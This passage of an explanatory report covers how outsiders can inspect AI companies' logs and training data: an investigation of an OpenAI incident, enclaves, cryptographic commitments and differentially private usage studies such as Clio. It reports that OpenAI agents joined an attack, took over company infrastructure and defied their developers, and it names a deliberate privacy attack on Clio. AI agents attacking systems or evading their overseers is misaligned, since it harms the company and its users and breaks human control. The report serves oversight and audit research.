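Critics thought three people were too few, and the period and questions too narrow, since the investigation skipped both the earlier message boards and the later takeover of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. They also objected to the use of a model that had taken part in the attack. Some refused to call the report independent, because OpenAI had chosen the scope, could redact the text, paid for the computing and would decide whether to invite anyone next time. They compared the arrangement unfavourably with aviation accident investigations,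 and wanted the law to require similar access after serious AI incidents if companies would not grant it voluntarily.

The objection about scope is correct, but it applies more to OpenAI than to the researchers, who listed the exclusions prominently. The objection about independence is only partly right. OpenAI controlled what the researchers could investigate and publish, but it does not seem to have controlled what they concluded. The report includes many findings that a company would rather not see published, such as that over 90% of the agents active on the board when the attack took off soon joined in. Compulsory access would still be an improvement, because investigators would no longer have to consider whether they would be invited back.

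OpenAI published its own account on the same day, 26 August. The account drew on the outside investigation, but the researchers did not see it before publication and were not allowed to check its claims. Forlini noted that it left out the specific prompt OpenAI had given the agents. There is no third source for what happened inside the company.

The Office of Rep. Casar wrote to OpenAI asking it to publish the logs of the incident. In its reply of 31 August, OpenAI pointed to its public statements and to the work by METR and Redwood. A second letter from the office called the reply insufficient because OpenAI had not released the logs. A company can thus use a limited inspection as a reason not to show anyone else the data. OpenAI had good grounds not to put the raw transcripts online, since they contain credentials and working attack methods, but congressional staff could have read them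 in a locked room. Congress instead heard from METR's president, who told a Senate subcommittee that policymakers need reliable, factual information about what AI systems have actually done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter, 2026).

### What METR wants from later investigations

Before the work began, METR had called on AI companies to keep systematic records of incidents in which agents defy their developers or users, and to investigate the worst ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It wants independent researchers to lead those investigations or at least review them thoroughly. METR had already documented 44 incidents at major developers, so it expects more investigations to be needed.

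The central aim is to find out what in the model's training led to the behaviour and whether the company's planned fix would remove it. METR believes this requires much more access than it had at OpenAI.

| Access METR recommends | Access in the OpenAI investigation |
|---|---|
| Running all the models involved and trying to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them missing a little activity |
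| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Automated searches of the training data for similar incidents | None; training was out of scope |
| Retraining with some of the data removed, for the most thorough investigations | None; training was out of scope |

METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner. The researchers' six days at OpenAI were a narrower investigation of this kind. They could show what the agents did and, with less certainty, the reasons the agents gave for it, but not why OpenAI's training had produced agents that behaved this way.

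The last two rows would require inspectors to examine training data as well as logs. For the searches, a model would read training records and flag any in which an agent had cheated or misused a system in a similar way. If training had often rewarded such behaviour, that would be a plausible cause. Reading one week of transcripts cost about $400,000 in credits, so a search through months of training would probably have to rely on samples.

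Finding similar behaviour in training would not prove that it caused the attack. To test that, the company would train a second version of the model without the suspect data and compare the two, which researchers call an ablation test. Only the company has the computers and data to do this for its largest models, so the outside researchers would need to choose what to remove and see enough of the process to know that the company had removed it.

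## Sending the analysis to the data: remote queries, secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs

The researchers from METR and Redwood had to work at OpenAI because the transcripts stayed there. An inspector can sometimes avoid such a visit through remote execution, which means sending the host a program to run on the data. The host returns the result, and the inspector never sees any of the records.

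### How OpenMined's software works

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, built an open-source library called PySyft for this purpose. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe the procedure. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a chatbot tells people facing eviction to see a lawyer:

1. The host copies the relevant logs to a secure server and gives the researcher mock data, which are invented conversations in the same format.
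2. The researcher writes a program and corrects it until it works on the mock data.
3. The researcher sends the host the program, with an explanation of the question and the method.
4. The host reads both and approves or refuses them.
5. The server runs the approved program on the real logs.
6. The researcher receives the agreed result, perhaps that the chatbot recommended a lawyer in 31% of 40,000 conversations.

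Mock data contain only the quirks the host thought to include. Real tenants misspell "eviction", paste in letters and switch languages halfway through. A program that works on the mock data may miss thousands of their conversations, and the researcher can't open the logs to find out.

OpenMined tried PySyft on social media data with the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, online services and civil society groups that formed after the 2019 terrorist shootings in New Zealand. Four outside researchers sent queries to LinkedIn and to Dailymotion, a French video site, according to *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, a case study on the British government's website.

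The researchers used Dailymotion data that linked each video's title and tags to how strongly the site's algorithm recommended it. They found that the algorithm did not disproportionately favour highly suggestive videos. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports that they also found the top 10% of Dailymotion videos received 75% of the recommendations, while LinkedIn spread its content more evenly.

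LinkedIn opened about 70 million rows of data, each showing the top post in one user's feed during one session. According to OpenDP, the project that supplied the software, LinkedIn allowed only differentially private queries, and its data managers set the privacy budget, a cap on how much the results could reveal.

The researchers got answers from data that outsiders rarely see. Because they never saw individual records, the pilot avoided the extensive legal review that such access usually requires. But the companies could refuse any question, and a company that knew its algorithm favoured suggestive videos would have had good reason to refuse this one. Beers and Toner therefore want legislation that could make companies run important studies they would rather decline.

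SafeInsights, an American hub for education research, is building a system that lets researchers send code to pupils' records, as OpenSAFELY does for patient records. *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models* (Zhang, Baker and colleagues, 2026) explains that removing identities from pupils' records takes so long that researchers typically study data that are years old. With SafeInsights, they could send code to an online learning platform, which would review it, run it on current data and check the aggregated results before releasing them.

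SafeInsights was still under development in mid-2026, so Zhang and colleagues rehearsed the process on a public dataset of 390,509 answers by 4,743 pupils. They compared four methods of predicting whether a pupil will solve the next maths problem, using code that returned only overall accuracy figures. The time saved would matter even more for AI logs, because a study of conversations from three years ago describes models that few people still use.

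### Secure enclaves and attestation

With plain remote execution, the inspector has to trust that the host ran the approved program and didn't make up the answer. A secure enclave removes much of the need for that trust, and *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how.

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private key for signing statements. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so someone who opened the machine and read the memory directly would find only scrambled data.

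As the enclave loads its software, from the lowest layers up to the inspector's program, it computes a hash of each layer. The chip signs the list of hashes, and this signed list is the attestation. The inspector compares the hashes in it with those of the software both sides agreed on. The inspector's request includes a fresh random number that the chip must sign too, so the host can't reuse an old attestation. If everything matches, the inspector sends any confidential material through an encrypted channel that only this enclave can read.

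A matching hash is useful only if the inspector knows what the software does. The inspector needs the source code and a way to build from it the exact file the enclave is running. Otherwise the attestation shows only that the enclave is running a particular program, which might copy everything to the host.

An enclave can also serve as a data clean room. After both sides checked the attestation, a publisher could load a list of unreleased books and an AI company could load its training corpus. The enclave would report only how many of the books appeared in the corpus, and then delete everything.

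### Hiding the inspector's tests

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that inspectors need privacy as much as hosts do. Let P be what a party wants to keep private and R what it requires from the other, with H for the host and I for the inspector. A mutual privacy problem exists when

$$P_H \cap R_I \neq \varnothing \quad \text{and} \quad P_I \cap R_H \neq \varnothing$$

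Each side needs something that the other wants to hide. The inspector may need to examine the training corpus. The host wants assurance that the inspector is following the agreed rules, and the obvious way to get it is to watch the inspector work.

Bucknall and colleagues compare the danger of a company gaming an inspection to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests from details such as the car's speed and the position of the steering wheel, and changed how the emission controls worked. An AI company that has seen an inspector's test questions could similarly train its model to answer them. The remote-execution workflow gives inspectors little protection against this, because the host reads their code before approving it.

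But evaluators may find less if they keep their methods secret from the company. After one outside evaluation, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that evaluators could get most of this benefit from better access and information, even if they sometimes rediscover what the company already knows. Some repeated work is acceptable when the company has a motive to cheat.

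In 2024 OpenMined tested an enclave with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the pilot in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, instead of one of its own, and the institute supplied five rows from a public set of biology questions. A researcher wrote the test using mock versions of the model and the questions, and staff on each side reviewed and approved the code. An enclave on an Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud then ran the test and shut down.

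The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of this, so people spent about 96% of the time agreeing on what to run. The institute could see the model's structure, and Anthropic could read the institute's code. OpenMined acknowledged in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the pilot did not protect anything confidential. The pilot was therefore a weak test of the procedure's security, though it was useful as a rehearsal.

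Google DeepMind went further in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that two organisations had tested the company's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model in an enclave, using questions that Google could not see. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used unreleased prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

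Google also wanted to hide some of its code, which made the agreement harder. OpenMined's solution is to let each party hide parts of its program, provided those parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Google's model relied on too much proprietary software for this to work in time, so nobody could inspect or restrict all the code, a limitation AVERI knew about and accepted.

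Google's services also signed and verified the attestation. In theory, an enclave is safe unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer work together to break it. Here, Google was both the cloud provider and the company whose model was being tested, so AVERI depended on it much more than "double-blind" suggests. This was still better than sending the prompts through Google's ordinary service, where the company would have received them as readable text. Using another company's cloud and an independent service to check the attestation would remove most of the remaining conflict of interest.

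Both pilots tested models, but logs may be easier to inspect in one respect. A program that searches text can be short and public, so neither side has to hide code. Only the search terms need to be secret, but then the host can't see whether the inspector is looking for copied novels or for one particular user. The program should therefore refuse to report results based on only a few people.

### What enclaves cost, and how they fail

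*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of testing a model in an enclave and publishing a signed result. The test used a compressed version of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on Amazon's enclaves, which did not support graphics chips.

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave on an ordinary processor | $5.80 | 1.84 |
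| Same number of processor cores, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| Graphics chip, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 |

The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the graphics chip. The paper's introduction gives the ratio as 21.7, but its detailed figures show that 21.7 is for the processor without an enclave.

At these rates, an inspector would pay roughly $5.8 million in the enclave, or $120,000 on the graphics chip, to have a model classify 20 million conversations of 5,000 tokens each, about the size of the ChatGPT sample in New York.

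Newer hardware has closed most of this gap. Enclaves on Nvidia's H100 add less than 5% computing overhead, according to an Nvidia figure cited by Trask and colleagues (2026). The overhead is higher when the inspector looks inside the model. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave computing, reports that the Brussels organisation Pour Demain measured 33% to 38% when using tools for this. Even so, overhead should no longer deter anyone whose task fits on one chip. Work spread over many chips is harder, and nobody has yet demonstrated this kind of evaluation on the largest models.

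Enclaves are also vulnerable to side-channel attacks, in which someone learns a secret from a by-product of the computation, such as how long it takes. Schnabl and colleagues cite these and other attacks on enclaves. According to the report on the 2024 pilot, large clusters create new opportunities for such attacks, because the timing of messages between chips could reveal details of the model. Manufacturers repair many such flaws, and the attestation includes the version of the chip's internal software, so an inspector can reject a chip that lacks the repairs.

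If the manufacturer's keys leaked, a thief could forge attestations. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit separately on enclaves from several makers. To fool a careful inspector, a forger would then have to fake attestations from every maker. However, the data would be in more places, and a flaw in any one enclave could expose it.

A sound enclave running a correct program will still give a false answer if the host loads false data. The enclave does prevent a developer from passing off a model's response to one query as its response to another, which Goyal and colleagues simulated. But the host could delete a week of logs before loading the rest, and the attestation would still be valid. Beers and Toner list deleted logs and swapped models among the problems that OpenMined's future systems might address. To prevent such tampering, the host has to commit to the contents of the data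 before it knows what an inspector will look for.

### Committing to a corpus with a Merkle tree

A host can do this for a training corpus by publishing a single hash on the day training starts. It divides the corpus into numbered pieces, such as individual documents, and hashes each one. It then joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains, called the root. The structure is a Merkle tree. For four pieces with hashes $h_1$ to $h_4$, where H is the hash function and the bar means joining end to end, the root is

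$$H\big(H(h_1 \,|\, h_2) \,|\, H(h_3 \,|\, h_4)\big)$$

The root is a few dozen characters long, whatever the size of the corpus. The host can deposit it with a court or a regulator without revealing the data. Changing a single comma in the corpus would change the root.

Suppose an inspector later asks for piece 3. The host supplies it along with $h_4$ and the combined hash of the first two pieces. The inspector hashes piece 3 and combines the result with the supplied hashes to recompute the root. If this matches the published root, piece 3 is the one the host committed to. For a corpus of a billion pieces, the host needs to supply only 30 hashes with each piece. The host should add a secret random number to every piece before hashing it. Otherwise, someone who received a hash could test guesses about the text behind it.

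Now suppose the host removed or altered 1% of the pieces after publishing the root, perhaps to hide pirated books. Each random check has a 99% chance of picking an intact piece. The chance that 300 independent checks all miss the changes is

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$$

or about 5%. The size of the corpus makes no difference, so 300 checks work as well on a billion documents as on a million.

Random checks are much worse at finding small changes. If the host altered only 0.1% of the pieces, 300 checks would miss the changes about 74% of the time, and the inspector would need about 3,000 checks to reduce that chance to 5%. A single missing novel would almost certainly go undetected. An inspector whose program can read the whole corpus should recompute the root instead, which would detect any change at all. Like any full search, this takes days for hundreds of terabytes.

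The commitment fixes the contents of a corpus, but it doesn't show that the host trained its model on that corpus. A company could commit to a collection of licensed text and train on a different one that includes pirated books. The root would match and every random check would succeed without revealing the pirated books.

### Proving which data trained a model

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduces several tests for checking what data a model was trained on. The company keeps a record of training that includes the data, the code and regular copies of the model, called checkpoints. An inspector then uses the tests to check whether the data could have produced those checkpoints.

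The company first hashes its data and uses the result as the seed for a random number generator. The generator sets the model's starting values and the order of the training documents. Changing a single document would produce a completely different order, so the company can't easily invent a second dataset afterwards that fits the same checkpoints.

The inspector also tests what each checkpoint remembers. Models predict text better when they have just trained on it, and Choi and colleagues measure this with

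$$M(d,W) = \text{average loss on unseen text} - \text{loss on document } d$$

where W is a checkpoint and loss measures how badly it predicts the text. M tends to peak at the first checkpoint after the model trained on a document. If the company invented a checkpoint or skipped much of the declared data, the peak is weak or missing.

This test can't find documents that the company never declared. In experiments on GPT-2, Choi and colleagues secretly added text to one of 18 segments of training, either 50% more of the same kind or 5% more in the form of computer code. The memory test missed both additions. But the model had changed by a suspiciously large amount during that segment, and retraining on the declared data alone produced a noticeably different model.

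The new tests added only 1.3% to the computation needed for training when the researchers sampled 1% of the data, although retraining suspicious segments takes more. Choi and colleagues concede that the method misses modest additions to a few segments and can't yet detect copyright violations, so a company that hid a few hundred novels would probably pass. The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, because nobody knows the data in advance. It would therefore do little to help METR find out whether training had rewarded OpenAI's agents for cheating.

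The inspector also has to see the data, the code and the model, which companies want to protect. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by letting a host show that it performed a calculation correctly on secret data. The host produces a short file that anyone can check without seeing the data.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called ZkAudit that uses such proofs. The host publishes commitments to its data and its finished model, with a proof that training on those data produced that model. This rules out even small undeclared additions to the training data, such as a few novels, which the tests on GPT-2 could not do. An outsider can then propose a question about the data or the model, and the host returns the answer with a proof that the answer came from the same data and model.

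| Question | Data | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Does a recommender rank an item unfairly low? (to within 5 percentage points) | Film ratings | $0.42 |
| Same question, to within 1 percentage point | Film ratings | $10.59 |
| Does any training image resemble a rights holder's image? | 1,020 photographs of flowers | $108 |
| How would different training inputs or settings change the recommendations? | Film ratings | $8,456 |

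Answering the last question takes a lot of computation because the host has to prove two complete training runs. Checking a proof took about a hundredth of a second.

These models and datasets were tiny. The copyright check cost about 10 cents per photograph, so checking a billion documents at the same rate would cost about $100 million. This estimate is rough, since text may be cheaper to compare than images. ZkAudit also reveals the model's structure, and the host sees every question. It can't show that the data were genuine before the host committed to them.

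*zkLLMPoT* (2026) extends the estimates to larger models, reporting proof times for 14 language-model designs with up to 13 billion parameters. The researchers timed the separate operations on a graphics chip, using artificial numbers and sequences of 512 tokens, and added up the times, but they did not prove a complete training run. Each of the 18,000 steps in Choi and colleagues' small GPT-2 experiment used 960 times as many tokens as one of these sequences.

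*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes ways to make proofs more manageable. A host can combine the proofs for separate steps into one certificate for the whole run, so the inspector has less to check. Another kind of proof shows only that a finished model reaches a stated score on inputs the auditor chose. The work it requires doesn't grow with the number of training steps, but an author couldn't learn from a good score whether a novel was in the training data.

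*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge audits for occasional checks where the parties trust only the cryptography and want evidence that anyone can recheck later. It recommends enclaves where the parties are willing to trust the hardware, and proofs on samples for fast-moving data streams, which would include usage logs. For a frontier company's training corpus, an enclave and a published root are the more realistic choice for now. They would let an inspector search the data the company committed to, but the inspector would still have to trust the company's claim that it trained on nothing else.

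## Releasing only statistics: company usage studies and differential privacy

A company can also analyse its own logs and publish only aggregate statistics. Outsiders do not read the conversations or run programs on them, but anyone may use the results. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published large studies of this kind.

### How Clio works

Anthropic built a system called Clio to find out what people do with its Claude models without having staff read their chats. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it processes a sample of conversations:

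1. A small, cheap Claude model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Anthropic calls these attributes facets, and instructs the model to leave out names, places and other identifying details.
2. Another program turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, then groups the conversations whose numbers are close together.
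3. Clio drops any group that contains too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger Claude model reads 50 answers from each remaining group, along with 50 from just outside it for contrast. It writes a title and a two-sentence description, again leaving out private information.
5. A final model scores each description for privacy from 1 to 5, and Clio deletes those that score 1 or 2. A score of 3 means that the details might narrow the search to a few thousand people.

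The bassoonist's message might become "The user asked whether a landlord could evict them after a complaint about mould" and end up in a group titled "Advise tenants on disputes with landlords". Analysts would see only the group's title, description and size. Processing 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81.

Anthropic staff checked 200 of the summaries and found 96% of them accurate. They also found that about 3% of the conversations in each group didn't clearly belong there. In a larger test, Clio sorted 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages and matched 94% of them to the right subject out of 20. On a similar set about harmful subjects, which matter most to a safety inspector, its accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues partly blame Claude's evasiveness, which also made those artificial conversations worse.

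To measure leakage, they checked 5,000 real conversations for details that could identify a person, a small group or an organisation. Such details appeared in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final descriptions. But a Claude model did this grading too. It was right on 98% of a separate set of test examples, but the leakage rates would leave out any kind of detail it tends to overlook.

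The test also measured only accidental leaks. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tried a deliberate attack on their own copy of Clio. They mixed invented medical chats with 1,000 real conversations from WildChat, and assumed an attacker who could plant further conversations in the data. The attacker knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the disease from the published descriptions. With Claude models running the copy, the attack succeeded for 39% of patients, compared with 22% for guessing from the known facts alone.

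The attack became much harder as the data grew. An attacker who knew five symptoms and answered only when sure could name the disease for 26% of patients among 1,000 conversations, but for only 2% among 100,000. Those few answers were all correct. Across four families of models, Clio's automated privacy check passed all 163 descriptions that had given away a disease, and gave more than half of them its top score.

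Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) calls this kind of attack possible but extremely difficult, because the company announces the sampling period only after a study and the planted chats would have to be randomly selected from an enormous volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that people involved in a study, or their acquaintances, could know about it in advance. The danger to an ordinary user does look small, but that is because Anthropic samples from so much traffic and has little to do with the automated check.

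Anthropic has since used Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights, for many studies. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reported that the company's index of AI use at work began with about a million conversations from one week, and that the company planned to update it every six months. In 2026 Anthropic published a similar analysis of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code.

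### OpenAI's study of ChatGPT

In September 2025 Aaron Chatterji and colleagues at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard published *How People Use ChatGPT*, which the newspapers later cited in their lawsuit. (The 2026 study of donated conversations has the same title.) Chatterji's team randomly selected about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. The researchers didn't read any of the messages. An OpenAI tool removed personal details, and then language models classified each message, using up to ten earlier messages as context.

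OpenAI fixed its categories in advance, whereas Clio derives its groups from the data. OpenAI's longest list had 333 categories of work activity. Fixed categories are safer because a model that can only choose from a list can't copy a user's words into the results. But they can't reveal a use of ChatGPT that nobody thought to list.

The study found that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Computer programming accounted for 4.2% of messages, and relationships and personal reflection for 1.9%.

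The researchers also wanted to know how people in different jobs used ChatGPT. An outside company collected employment and education details from public sources for about 130,000 users. Handing these details to OpenAI would have let it attach a job history to each person's chats, so the two companies used a data clean room. A committee of six of the paper's authors, and then the outside company, had to approve the code for every analysis. The room released results only for groups of at least 100 users. If 99 anaesthetists were in the data, their results could appear only in a broader category such as medical professionals. The outside company deleted the employment data when the study ended.

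A clean room suited this work because the researchers needed only averages for large groups. The double approval protected users but gave nobody outside the project a say in which questions the researchers asked.

Other companies now have comparable systems. According to Annamalai and colleagues, Google's ATLAS sorts conversations into categories after removing personal details, while a Microsoft system for studying health chats groups summaries much as Clio does. They think both systems are vulnerable to attacks like theirs, but have not tested either.

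### Why a minimum group size isn't enough

A minimum group size can fail to protect privacy when readers can find a withheld figure by subtraction. Anthropic gives the example of 100 conversations in which 70% of users showed low frustration and 29% medium. Even if the company withholds the last category because it is too small, a reader can work out that one user was highly frustrated.

Comparing two tables can also reveal information about one person. Suppose one table covers 140 tenants in a district and another covers the 139 who don't play the bassoon. Both groups are larger than 100, but subtracting one table from the other gives the figures for the one woman who does.

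The noise in differentially private statistics prevents this. Let $x$ be the logs and $x'$ the same logs without one person's data. A method $M$ is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results $E$,

$$\Pr[M(x) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') \in E]$$

and the same holds with $x$ and $x'$ swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets how much one person can matter. If ε is 0, the results can't depend on that person at all. If it is 1, the person's data can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. If it is 10, the factor is about 22,000, which is very little protection in the worst case. Some methods also add a tiny amount, δ, to the right-hand side, to allow for rare failures.

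For example, suppose a published table that leaves out a tenant's chats has a 10% chance of making her landlord suspicious. If the table includes her chats and ε is 1, the chance is at most 27%. This limit holds however much the landlord already knows, even if he has read every other user's conversations.

### A worked example

Suppose a host wants to publish how many conversations about eviction it had in a month. It counts at most 10 from each user, so adding or removing one person changes the total by at most 10. It then adds a random number $z$ from the Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked curve centred on zero:

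$$p(z) = \frac{1}{2b}\,e^{-|z|/b} \qquad b = \frac{10}{\varepsilon}$$

With an ε of 1, the scale $b$ is 10. Removing one person shifts the whole curve by at most 10, so the likelihood of any published number changes by at most a factor of $e^{10/10}$ (about 2.7), which is the limit in the definition.

The chance that the error is larger than some number $t$ is $e^{-t/10}$. Setting this to 5% gives

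$$t = 10 \ln 20 \approx 30$$

so 95% of errors are within about 30. If the true count is 50,000, the host will usually publish a number between 49,970 and 50,030, which is accurate enough for almost any purpose. If the true count is 20, the published number will usually fall between −10 and 50. A reader couldn't confidently distinguish it from zero, since a true count of zero would come out as 20 or more about 7% of the time.

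The limit of 10 conversations also distorts the total. Someone who asked about eviction 200 times counts only 10 times, so the host undercounts its heaviest users. It could raise the limit, but it would then have to add more noise for everybody.

### Protecting users or conversations

Under the definition, the host decides which data $x'$ omits. In the example, $x'$ omits everything from one user, but the host could instead protect each conversation separately. One conversation changes the count by only 1, so the scale of the noise would fall to 1 and 95% of errors would be within 3, which is small enough for the count of 20 to remain useful.

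However, the tenant may have discussed her eviction in ten conversations. If each conversation has an ε of 1, her overall protection weakens to an ε of 10. The host could truthfully advertise an ε of 1 whether the figure applies to each user or each conversation, so a reader needs to know which it is.

Each new result also reveals a little more. The values of ε for separate results add up, and the privacy budget limits their total. Without this limit, an inspector could ask the same question 100 times and average the answers. Most of the noise would cancel out, leaving an error of about 3, but the total ε would be 100.

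If the host wants to answer ten questions within a total ε of 1, each question gets an ε of 0.1. The noise scale rises to 100 and 95% of errors are within 300, so the count of 50,000 is still useful but a count of 500 no longer is.

Some results don't add to the total. If the host counts users by country and each user belongs to only one country, the whole table uses no more of the budget than a single count. Readers can also recalculate or summarise published figures as often as they like without weakening anyone's protection.

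When several inspectors use the same logs, they have to share the privacy budget. A researcher who asks fifty exploratory questions leaves less for a regulator who arrives later. Waiting for next month's logs doesn't fully solve this, because many of the same people will be in them. What the two months of logs reveal about each person adds up.

### Urania

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) at Google built *Urania*, a differentially private system that produces the same kind of results as Clio. Like Clio, Urania summarises conversations and groups similar ones, but it adds noise when it calculates each group's centre and size. It also drops small groups. In each remaining group, a model labels a sample of conversations with up to five keywords each, from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and gives the most common keywords to another model, which writes the group's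 description without seeing any conversations.

Unlike Clio, this method guarantees privacy without depending on a language model to follow instructions. If a model picks a revealing keyword for one conversation, the noise still limits how much that keyword can affect the description.

Clio's code isn't public, so Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified imitation of it. They ran both on a public collection of chats and measured how many of the imitation's topics Urania also found.

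| Urania's privacy setting | ε for grouping | ε for keyword counts | Topics found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | None | None | 90.7% |
| Very low | 10 | 5 | 72.3% |
| Low | 8 | 4 | 46.1% |
| Medium | 4 | 2 | 27.1% |
| High | 2 | 1 | 7.8% |

Two further steps, choosing the keyword list and measuring the groups, each used an ε of 1. Even the "high" setting therefore has a total ε of 5, which allows a factor of about 150. Urania missed more than 90% of the topics at that setting. Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the noisy grouping method, which produced about 3,700 groups at the lowest level of privacy but only 300 at the highest, so a better method might recover some of the missed topics.

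The descriptions also became vaguer. When a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, the imitation of Clio filed the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication". Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", probably because its keyword list didn't include "Russian".

A language model judge nevertheless preferred Urania's descriptions in 62% to 70% of comparisons. A later Google study, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation and editing?* (2026), cites this preference to support the method. The preference is weak evidence because the judge gave both systems average scores below 1.4 out of 5, and Liu and colleagues themselves suspect that people would mind the lost detail more than the judge did.

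Urania resisted the attack better than Clio did. With an ε of 25 and Claude models, the share of the attacker's confident answers that were correct fell from 100% to 48%. With an ε of 50, it was 65%, and for one other family of models it was still 100%. Both ε values are far higher than a careful host would choose, so this was a severe test.

Urania protects individual conversations rather than users, so someone who returns to the same subject every day gets much less protection than the stated ε suggests. Liu and colleagues leave protection for whole users to future work. Researchers are still trying to improve on the method, and *SHIP* (2026) uses it as one of five differentially private baselines.

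### Google's provably private insights

With Urania, outsiders still have to trust that Google ran the program it described. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes another Google system that removes much of the need for this trust by running the analysis in secure enclaves.

Google uses the system to study Recorder, an app on its Pixel phones that transcribes speech. The developers wanted to know whether people were recording meetings, reminders or notes to themselves. If a user has switched on a setting called "Improve for everyone", the phone encrypts some transcripts and uploads them with a list of the programs allowed to process them. An enclave holds the decryption keys and releases them only to those programs, which must also run in enclaves. A small language model sorts the transcripts by topic, and another program counts the transcripts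 in each topic and adds noise to the counts. Google receives only the noisy counts.

The published example has an ε of 1 for each user, which is much stronger protection than any of Urania's settings. Its task is also easier, because the model only sorts transcripts into topics and doesn't have to discover groups or write descriptions. At any time, the developers can change the question the model answers, because the noise is added after it answers. Even a question designed to single out one user would not reveal that person's answer.

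Google has published the code and the signatures of the programs that process the data. Outsiders can rebuild the programs and use attestation to confirm that the enclaves are running them. Lagzdin and Ramage acknowledge that the guarantee is subject to the known weaknesses of enclaves.

This suits data that start out on a user's phone, because Google never needs a readable copy. Chatbot companies, however, usually store readable conversations on their own servers. A chatbot company could still use the same system to prove that a published figure came from an approved program, but not that the company did nothing else with the logs.

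### What an outsider can check

Outsiders can check how Google's system protects users, but not whether its figures are accurate. If the small model mislabels half the business meetings as reminders, nobody can open the transcripts to find out. Google also chooses the question and the topics, and the figures cover only users who switched on the setting.

Outsiders can partly check the classifiers used in the studies of Claude and ChatGPT. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published many of the instructions they gave their models, and OpenAI also released its classifications of 100,000 messages from WildChat. Anyone can compare these classifications with the original messages. But a classifier that works on WildChat may do worse on the company's own logs.

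Outsiders also have to accept the company's choice of whose conversations to include. OpenAI left out deleted conversations and those from business accounts, banned accounts, users who said they were under 18, people using ChatGPT without logging in, and anyone who had opted out of having their chats used for training. Most of these exclusions respect users' wishes or protect children, and the paper states them clearly. But they make the study a poor guide to harm, because teenagers are among the users people worry about most and OpenAI presumably banned some accounts for misuse.

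### Letting outside researchers set the questions

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups choose the questions for studies of its usage data. The groups were a Stanford lab that studies how people work with AI, an Oxford lab that studies how people feel while using it, and METR, which wanted to know how much time coding agents save. Anthropic believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's usage data.

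Each group wrote questions for Claude to answer about every conversation. The groups tried their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations and correct mistakes. Anthropic's legal and privacy staff reviewed the final versions, and Anthropic then ran each set on about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers received only the descriptions and totals.

The agreements limited Anthropic's review to user privacy, confidential information, details that could help people misuse Claude, and accuracy. The researchers could publish findings that embarrassed the company. Before handing over the results, Anthropic staff read every description and removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of them in each study, mainly to hide how users had got around Claude's safeguards. They told the researchers why in each case. They also withheld the answers to one of Oxford's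 questions because they suspected its wording had produced misleading descriptions.

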